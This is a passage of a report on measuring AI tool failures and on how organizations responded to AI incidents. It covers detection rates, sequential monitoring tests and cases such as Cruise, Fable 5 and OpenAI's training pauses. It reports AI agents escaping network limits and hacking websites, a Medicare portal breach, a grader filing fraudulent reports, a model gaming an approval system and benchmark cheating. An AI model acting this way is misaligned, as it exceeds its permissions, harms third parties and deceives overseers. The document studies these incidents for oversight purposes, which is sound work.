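Critics also question the attention that never events receive. The NHS records about 400 a year among roughly 2.4 million safety incidents, or one in 6,000, and many cause no lasting harm. Staff who followed every instruction can face an intensive investigation that implies they didn't. Supporters reply that the list draws attention to basic failures, and that a hospital's response to a never event shows a lot about its safety culture.

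NHS England's *Never Events framework* reports that 66% of respondents to a 2024 consultation called the framework unfit for purpose and 8% called it effective. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* lists 864 responses. Most came from individuals who work in health and social care, some of whom have a personal interest in less scrutiny. But their view agrees with HSIB's independent finding about the barriers.

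NHS England announced in September 2025 that it would explore replacing its never events framework with one that no longer requires events to be wholly preventable. It aimed to finish this exploratory phase within six months. In July 2026 it was still publishing figures under the old framework, which remains in force until a new one is ready. Hospitals must still record each never event, but they now respond under a newer policy that emphasizes proportionate investigation. *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?*, a summary of NHS data by the law firm Higgs LLP, gives a provisional total of 403 never events for the year to March 2026.

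### What carries over to AI tools

A company investigating an AI agent can often trace the cause of a failure more directly than a drug regulator can. Doctors who see a patient with liver failure have to work out whether a drug or a virus caused it, which is a large part of why they need background rates. An agent's log will often show exactly which command deleted the records, so the company in the records example can establish that the agent caused the deletion without knowing how often such deletions happen otherwise.

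A company still needs a background rate to judge whether the agent is worse than its staff, and few companies have a good one. Suppose the staff had completed a million similar tasks over ten years without a comparable deletion. By the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per 100,000 tasks. At that rate, the staff would have a 26% chance of at least one deletion in a year of 100,000 tasks. So even when the staff have a perfect record, one deletion by the agent is much weaker evidence against it than two cases of PML were against natalizumab.

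The European list of designated events is easier to copy. A company can decide in advance that certain incidents will get a review after one report, whatever the failure rate. Misspelled names are too common to belong on such a list, and the company can track them statistically. Because AI tools fail in so many ways, the entries should describe the harm instead of the mechanism. "Loss of customer data" covers deletion, overwriting and any other cause. A listed incident should require the company to investigate but not to withdraw the tool, so that a false alarm takes a few days of an engineer's time instead of losing the company a year's savings.

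Hy's law is harder to copy for AI agents. An agent's blocked attempts to delete records are an early warning, much like raised bilirubin. But doctors could estimate that severe injuries occur at a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases because human livers work alike and doctors had seen many drugs damage them over several decades. Nobody has a comparable ratio for blocked and successful deletions, and a new model or a wider permission could change it suddenly. An organization has good reason to investigate blocked attempts, but it can't reliably calculate from them how many deletions will follow.

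Natalizumab was the same molecule when it returned in 2006 as it had been in 2005, so the records of 3,000 earlier patients still applied. An AI agent's earlier records may no longer apply if the developer replaces its model during a suspension. However, software is much easier to repair. Railway was able to add a delay to delete commands, whereas nobody could alter natalizumab to remove the risk of PML.

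The 737 MAX is a warning to companies that rely on people to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Suppose the company keeps its agent running after the deletion because an employee must now approve every delete command. If the company assumes employees will stop 99 of every 100 wrong commands but they stop only 90, ten get through instead of one, and its forecast of future deletions is too low by a factor of ten. Employees who have approved hundreds of harmless commands may well stop reading them carefully. The company should test employees with planted errors, as it would test an automatic check, before it relies on their approvals.

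"Never event" is a useful category for failures that a technical barrier prevents. If the database rejects every delete command from the agent's account, a single deletion by the agent means that somebody has removed the barrier or the agent has found a way around it. The company should then stop the agent until its engineers know which, however much the agent saves on average. If the only barrier is a line in the agent's instructions or a check by a busy employee, the company should expect the failure to happen at some rate and plan for it. Calling it a never event would mainly give that employee a reason not to report it.

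## What must be recorded so that failures can be compared with successes?

After a deletion, a company can usually describe the failure in detail but often can't say how many similar tasks went well, how many delete commands a permission setting blocked, or how many mistakes employees fixed without reporting them. If it starts recording these things only after the deletion, it has no earlier failure rate to compare with the new one.

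### The minimum record

| What to record | In the records example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by type of use | 1,000 tasks with permission to delete, 99,000 without | Gives each kind of failure the right denominator |
| Version | The model, instructions, permissions and connected systems for each task | Separates the current tool's results from those of older versions |
| Severity | The cost to the company, the cost to customers, and whether anyone can undo the harm | Provides the data for estimates of expected loss and tail loss |
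| Near misses | Delete commands that a setting blocked, or that failed by luck | Reveals dangerous behavior before it causes a loss |
| Human corrections | Each change that staff make to the agent's work, and the time it takes | Shows the agent's own error rate and the cost of supervision |
| Baseline failures | The staff's errors on similar tasks, under the same checks | Shows whether the agent is worse than the old method |

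Because people tend to remember near misses as successes, each entry for one should state what prevented the harm.

Companies easily overlook human corrections because each correction removes the error that prompted it. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 3% of tasks, and staff correct five out of six before a customer notices. Customers then see mistakes in 0.5% of tasks, and a manager might conclude that the agent is accurate enough to work alone. Without the staff, customers would see six times as many mistakes.

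Exposure can be harder to count than failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, notes that employees may use AI services on their personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. Developers can count requests to a model, but they often don't know what customers use it for unless the customers tell them.

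Detailed logs can also contain personal data. For most tasks, the company can store the type of task, the version and the outcome, and delete the text after a set period. Engineers will need the full transcript of any task that went wrong, so that period should be long enough for people to notice errors that take time to appear.

### Failures that nobody detects

Even a careful record includes only the failures that someone noticed. If reviewers catch 40% of failures, 10 recorded failures imply about 25:

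10 ÷ 0.40 = 25

The company can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors among ordinary tasks. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 40%, but with only 50 errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The company would then estimate that the 10 recorded failures came from a total of between 18 and 38.

Two people can also review the same tasks separately. If each finds 10 failures, and four failures appear on both lists, the second reviewer caught four of the first reviewer's 10. This again suggests a detection rate of 40% and a total of 25 failures. The true total is higher if both reviewers tend to miss the same failures, as they probably do when errors are subtle.

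Automatic monitors can miss failures and raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. Suppose a monitor flags 50 tasks and reviewers confirm 10 failures. If the monitor catches 40% of failures, the estimated total is 25 (10 ÷ 0.4). Applying the same correction to all 50 flags would give 125.

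An AI checker can also be unreliable in ways its developer doesn't expect. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model, which graded the agent's research, did not consistently flag this. In another case, on 6 October 2026, one of OpenAI's automatic graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

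Undetected errors distort a comparison between an agent and staff most when reviewers catch a larger share of one group's errors than of the other's. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 tasks, and the staff make 2,000 in the same number of similar tasks. Because the agent logs everything it does, reviewers catch 80% of its errors but only 20% of the staff's. The company then records 800 errors for the agent and 400 for the staff, so the agent seems to make twice as many errors when it actually makes half as many.

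To prevent this, the company can give a small random share of the tasks to staff and have reviewers check all the work in the same way, without knowing who did it.

### How publicity can imitate a worsening tool

Detection rates also change over time, especially after an incident. In this example, the agent makes 25 errors every month, but staff pay more attention after a deletion and then gradually relax.

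| Period | Actual errors per month | Share that staff report | Reported errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| First month afterwards | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Six months afterwards | 25 | 48% | 12 |

The number of reports alone can't be used to tell whether the agent got worse or whether a change to its instructions helped, because a real doubling of errors, with staff still reporting 40%, would also have produced 20 reports. A manager who saw reports double could reasonably think the agent was getting worse. If engineers had also rewritten its instructions in the first month, the later fall from 20 to 12 would look like proof that the new instructions worked.

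Random audits avoid most of this problem because a computer chooses which tasks to check, regardless of what staff are worried about or whether the press has covered a deletion. Suppose reviewers compare 500 randomly chosen tasks a month with the original documents and find a wrong contract date in 10 of them. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.7%.

It may still make the reviewers more careful, so the company should keep planting errors in the audit sample and check whether reviewers find the same share as before. If they do, a change in the audited error rate is much more likely to reflect a change in the agent's work.

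A simple random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If one task in 100,000 ended in a deletion, a sample of 500 has a 0.5% chance of including it. The company could instead review all 1,000 tasks in which the agent could delete something, and one in 100 of the other 99,000. If reviewers found 5 errors in the tasks with delete permission and 10 in the sample of ordinary tasks, the estimated total would be:

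5 + (10 × 100) = 1,005 errors

Each error in an ordinary task counts 100 times because reviewers checked only one such task in 100.

### Checking the results as they arrive

A company that audits its agent every week will want to check the results just as often. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks, because their 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check. If the company tests each month's results separately and nothing has changed, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the running total lowers this risk because successive totals share most of their data, but the chance of a false alarm is still about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and 32% after 50.

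The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allows for a look after every task. The company could use it to monitor wrong contract dates as follows:

1. **Choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one.** The agent gains $2.50 a task after the cost of deletions. If each wrong date costs $100, an error rate of 1% leaves a gain of $1.50 a task, and a rate of 4% produces a loss of $1.50. The company chooses 1% and 4%.
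2. **Choose how often the test may be wrong.** The company accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when the true rate is 1%, and a 10% chance of no alarm when it is 4%.
3. **Calculate the thresholds.** The upper one is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89, and the lower one is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25.
4. **Update the score after each audited task.** The score starts at zero. A task with a wrong date adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.01) = 1.39. A correct task adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.99), which is about −0.031.
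5. **Stop at a threshold.** If the score reaches 2.89, the company treats the error rate as unacceptable. If it falls to −2.25, the company treats the rate as acceptable and starts again from zero.

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between error rates of 4% and 1%. For example, reviewers might audit 50 random tasks a week and update the score each Friday.

| Week | Wrong dates in 50 tasks | Change in score | Score |
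|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3 | +2.7 | 3.8 |

The score passes the upper threshold in week 4, after seven errors in 200 tasks. Three errors in the first 44 tasks would have raised the alarm sooner. If the first 74 tasks had all been correct, the score would have reached the lower threshold.

If reviewers update the score after every task, the test needs roughly 120 tasks on average when the true rate is 1% or 4%. A fixed-size test would need about 200 tasks to be equally reliable. The sequential test takes longest when the true rate is about halfway between those rates. At that point the agent roughly breaks even, and a quick decision matters least.

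Many organizations use a related method, the cumulative-sum chart, for continuous monitoring. It uses the same additions but resets the score to zero whenever it would turn negative, so months of good results can't delay the alarm when a tool gets worse. The company has to set the threshold according to how many false alarms it can tolerate, because any chart that runs long enough will eventually produce one.

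The sequential test is much less useful for deletions. If the company wanted to distinguish one deletion per 100,000 tasks from five, each deletion would add ln 5 = 1.61 to the score, and every 1,000 tasks without one would subtract 0.04. With the same thresholds, the alarm would come after two deletions at the earliest, when the company would already have lost $300,000.

Charts cannot protect a company from a first catastrophe. Until it happens, each task completed without incident makes the agent's record look better, and the $10 million loss would be the first failure in it. A chart of blocked delete commands might give some warning, but only measures such as tighter permissions and offsite backups can limit the first loss.

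### What public sources can supply

A company with little experience of its own may look for failure rates in public collections, but these mostly list failures without recording how often the systems were used. By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697.

The database includes deliberate misuse as well as failures. One entry, added in September 2026, concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a license-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. He was arrested in 2022, so plotting incidents by entry date would place this one four years too late.

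The OECD's monitor covers an equally mixed set of events. *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* is about false allegations that a model generated about a real person. *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash* is about a feature that made images from people's public photos without their explicit consent. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is about the closure of a safety team, which may make failures more likely but isn't a failure of a tool. AI writes the summaries and explains why each event qualifies. The entries classify the harm but don't estimate exposure.

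Even researchers with access to complete test results may publish only the most interesting failures. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only 18 incidents from those evaluations. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 incidents of scheming or similar behavior among more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on the social network X. That is about 0.4%, but a company needs a different denominator, because people are more likely to share a transcript when something strange has happened. The researchers allowed for publicity by comparing the growth in incidents with the growth in general discussion of AI misbehavior, and incidents grew faster. But the number of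 people using agents may also have grown, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

#### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI's disclosures show how hard it is to infer a trend from published cases. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software, disclosed that it had been hacked by unknown AI models, which turned out to be OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know until then that their models had broken out for a second time. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways.

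By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, according to Forlini, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. All four cases it added that week dated from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September.

The 19 cases surge in the autumn when plotted by publication date, but seem to peak in early summer and then decline when plotted by the date they happened. Some of that decline may be real, because OpenAI has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. But some cases from August and September may not have come to light yet. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which should raise the share of failures it catches. Any organization should therefore record when each failure happened, when someone found it and when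 its detection methods changed.

The 19 cases aren't a complete count either. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases makes sense if the purpose is to show what can go wrong, but it makes a frequent failure look as rare as one that happened once. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports further discoveries by outsiders.

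OpenAI searched what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past incidents. If that meant two billion runs, the 19 cases it published would be about one per 100 million, but this would not be a usable failure rate. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, nobody knows what share of failures the search caught, and many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach an outside system.

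A developer could publish better figures. AI News describes an OpenAI monitor that reads the full record of every session of the company's standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning and tool use. OpenAI could use it to report confirmed failures per million sessions for each type of task, and an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses.

#### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament.

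| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

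OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for how it handled the response.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. A report on the portal's security in July or August would probably have left the breach out, because the agency didn't yet know about it. Since failures can come to light this late, an organization shouldn't treat a month's count as final too soon. It can publish a provisional count and revise it as it learns of more failures.

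### Monitoring and reporting rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for monitoring and incident reporting. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Some of this data may come from organizations that use the systems, and it could include exposure, meaning how much the systems are used.

Article 73 covers only failures. It requires developers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the 2026 amendment, the duties in both articles start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

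A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers send these reports to the authorities, not to the public. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit clearly into any of the code's categories.

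The code's deadlines, like those in Article 73, run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a similar rule had applied in Australia, a five-day limit could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, but only better detection could have shortened the 54 days before that.

US rules for medical devices also apply to AI software that legally counts as a device. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This brings some near misses into the record, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires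 actual harm.

The FDA publishes many of these reports but warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails, because they are incomplete and don't record how much the device is used.

NIST has not yet turned its work on monitoring into a standard. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its wider effects on society. They found no agreed standards for what to measure or how. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Others reported that organizations often have no plan for responding to the anomalies they detect.

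## What have organizations done after AI incidents?

Most research on how organizations respond to AI incidents without a plan covers cases that turned into public disputes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to end the use of harmful algorithms, including chatbots, hiring tools, policing software and systems that allocate welfare benefits. At the time of the study, organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems and were still using the other 16.

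From news articles, court documents and public records, Johnson and colleagues built a timeline of each case and identified six phases:

1. **Discovery:** People learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** Critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. **Dissemination:** They take the evidence to a wider audience through the press, social media or protests.
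4. **Dialogue:** The owner of the system denies, ignores or accepts the criticism.
5. **Decision:** The owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or regulator ends its use.
6. **Death:** The owner winds the system down and may compensate people for past harm.

A case can skip a phase or return to an earlier one, and many owners tried to repair a system before abandoning it. Some repairs replaced most of the system. Epic rebuilt its sepsis prediction tool, which several hundred US hospitals used, after outside researchers found flaws in it. The new version used different inputs, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

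Most organizations that abandoned a system did so by choice, and publicity seems to have hurried them. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that screened reports of child maltreatment, and dropped it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Court cases took years, and lawyers in one Idaho case spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over cuts to home care. Publicity can get results that slower procedures don't, but it doesn't change how often a tool fails.

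Organizations that stopped using an AI system seldom repaired the harm it had already done. Most did not revisit its past decisions. Employers, for example, did not look again at the résumés a tool had rejected. British exam boards, however, canceled the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

### The reasons for giving up a system

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, asked why organizations stop building or using AI systems. They identified six kinds of reason in about 160 publications. They then searched a public incident database, the AIAAIC Repository, for entries in which the organization's response included words such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". Of 2,109 entries, 143 matched and 91 involved an AI system that an organization had abandoned. In 77 of the 91 cases, the system had already been in use. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed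 practitioners, who described 12 systems their organizations had abandoned.

| Reason that contributed to the decision | 91 database cases | 12 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, experts or the public | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23 or 26 | 11 |
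| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |
| Changes or conflicts inside the organization | 3 or 10 | 8 |

A case can have several reasons, and Chappidi and Singh give two slightly different counts for some of the reasons. The first column covers all 91 systems, not just the 77 in use.

Poor performance contributed to only 23 of the 91 decisions in the database. In most of the others, critics objected to problems such as discrimination or surveillance, which data on accuracy or time saved would not have measured. Better evidence of average usefulness might not have changed many of those decisions.

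The survey results are almost the opposite, partly because only one of the 12 systems had reached deployment. But outsiders also rarely see budgets and internal disputes. Critics had complained about misinformation before Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca, but Stanford's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. The database counts therefore reflect the reasons that became public. Most practitioners who answered the survey said their organizations had no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system.

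Neither study can show what share of incidents lead to withdrawal. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so 24 out of 40 does not measure how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if just one of its users dropped it, as happened with a policing tool that dozens of US cities had bought.

Chappidi and Singh left out systems that returned after a repair or suspension. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its hiring software and kept the rest. A company considering a restriction would learn most from such cases, and no count of abandoned systems includes them. Five better-known incidents show more fully how organizations have restricted AI systems and returned them to use.

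### Cruise's crash and its incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact, and then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

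Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, at the rate of 0.21 per million miles used in Waymo's comparison. The comparison is rough because the two companies drove in different places and at different hours, but one serious injury was not good evidence that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers.

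However, the dragging was a systematic failure. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles without a repair.

Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash and relied on a video to explain it, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video. Two days after the suspension, it stopped its driverless service nationwide.

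A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings. It blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

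New software could stop Cruise's cars from dragging another pedestrian, but by leaving the dragging out of its account of the crash, the company also gave regulators reason to doubt its safety figures. They depended on Cruise for most of what they knew about its cars' five million miles.

The DMV set no end date and said it would restore the permits only when Cruise met its requirements. Cruise resumed driving in other states in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but never restarted its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The suspension probably contributed, but Cruise might have failed anyway.

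### Restrictions that left the model in use

In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface. Google said that it had made Gemma for developers and that other people had been using AI Studio to ask it factual questions.

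This restriction changed who was likely to ask Gemma about a senator, but it didn't change the model itself. A developer who sent the same question through the API could still get a false allegation. Google couldn't have withdrawn Gemma completely, because anyone can download and run it. People had downloaded Gemma models more than 150 million times by May 2025, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of questions asked, not the number of downloads. Google's announcement set no condition for Gemma's return to AI Studio.

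After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, its founder, Jeremy Crane, also planned to keep using AI, though not necessarily the same agent and model. The main change was that Railway delayed delete commands. Crane might have been right to rely on a better safeguard instead of giving up AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce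 Department had issued the order.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The administration feared that hostile users could do the same (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic said it knew of no case in which a bypass had led to harm.

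Anthropic objected that the government had ignored what other models could already do. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

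Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. But the order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't judge the government's reasons. Even a narrow bypass can be a warning if nobody yet knows how much further it reaches, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving officials earlier access to powerful new models and telling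 them quickly about serious bypasses.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the product was slightly more restricted when users regained access.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate bypasses on four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the company and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have based their arguments on the same criteria.

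### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent practicing web searches during training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months. The first pause lasted two weeks, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had announced stronger controls in August.

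OpenAI had based its safety case for the training run on two assumptions, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026): that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first was false, but monitoring did flag the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, though, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Detection was far quicker than in the Medicare breach, but it was of limited use without a working way to stop the agent.

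OpenAI first stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming it had closed the gap and doing further testing with people trying to break the system. The wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behavior on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so outside pressure may have affected the timing.

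The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which addresses the failed shutdown. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before they continue it. The company expects to pause again as new problems appear. On 28 September, it separately delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

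OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it learned to work around an approval system. Each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions and tested the new safeguards on the earlier incidents before bringing the model back.

### How the responses compare

| Case and failure | Known exposure | Who acted, and how soon | What stopped | Condition for return | Outcome |
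|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: car dragged a pedestrian | About 5 million driverless miles | California's DMV, after 22 days | Driverless service in California, then everywhere | Meeting the DMV's requirements | Driverless service never resumed |
| Gemma: false allegation | Downloads, but no count of answers | Google, within days of the complaint | Access through AI Studio | None announced | Developers kept access |
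| PocketOS: agent deleted live data | Not reported | Railway, which restored the data and later changed its product | Immediate deletion through Railway's API | None needed | The founder kept using AI |
| Fable 5: bypass of safeguards | Three days of public use | US government, three days after release | All access | None in the order, as far as Anthropic has disclosed | Back after 19 days with a stricter filter |
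| OpenAI: agent reached the internet | Not reported | OpenAI, within hours for one run and five days for the rest | Training, evaluation and tool use for its top models | A confirmed repair and further testing | Resumed after 11 days |

Three of the five responses extended well beyond the original failure. Cruise's suspension grew from one state to the whole country, and OpenAI's grew from one training run to all of them. Anthropic's grew from foreign nationals to every user because the company had no quick way to tell which users the order covered.

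An organization can choose a narrow restriction during an incident only if its systems already allow one, and this limit also helps to explain other responses. Waymo could stop driving on freeways and continue on city streets. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within days, so ChatGPT's users still had a working product. NEDA took Tessa down entirely, although good evidence still supported the scripted version.

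A regulator, a senator and a national government prompted three of the responses. Crane discovered the PocketOS deletion as a customer, and only the OpenAI pause began with the developer's own monitoring. This pattern fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that public criticism speeds up a response, but public cases are also the ones outsiders are most likely to have noticed.

Failure rates had little visible influence on the first decision in any of the five cases. Cruise published its estimate only with the recall, two weeks after the DMV had acted. Anthropic's argument about weaker models concerned what an attacker could gain, not how often an attack would succeed. Those who set conditions for a return mostly asked for a repair and evidence that it worked, which is sensible when the failure is systematic and engineers can replay it.

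### Why the best response remains unknown

None of these organizations tested what would have happened if they had responded differently. Cruise estimated that without a software repair, its cars would have had a 5% to 39% chance of another such collision over the next five million miles. So even if the DMV had done nothing, there would probably have been no repeat over that distance. An observer who saw no such collision in the year after the suspension could not tell whether the suspension had prevented one.

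Organizations also tend to respond more severely to worse failures. If companies withdraw the tools that cause disasters and keep those that cause minor trouble, the companies that kept their tools will look better off afterwards, even if withdrawal was right in every case. Counting later incidents instead favors withdrawal, because an unused tool can't fail, and the count omits the time the tool would have saved. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of what users lost during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, or of how many attacks it prevented.

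A developer with many customers could find out more easily. Suppose the same agent deletes records at 200 similar companies, and half remove its permission to delete while the other half require an employee to approve each deletion. If all 200 record their tasks, later losses and staff time in the same way, the developer can compare the two restrictions directly. The comparison would be fairest if the restrictions were assigned at random, since the most worried companies would otherwise pick the stricter one.

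## How should an organization choose between keeping, restricting and withdrawing a tool?

Few organizations will ever have a controlled comparison of keeping, restricting and withdrawing a tool, so they have to estimate the downsides of each. They can easily overlook the downsides of withdrawal. People who give up a tool start using something else, which may also do harm.

### What stopping can cost

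The best-known estimate of such harm comes from air travel. In the last three months of 2001, after the 11 September attacks, Americans flew 12% to 20% fewer miles each month than a year earlier. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) asked whether some of them died on the road because they drove instead. According to the paper, a nonstop flight was about as dangerous as driving 12 miles.

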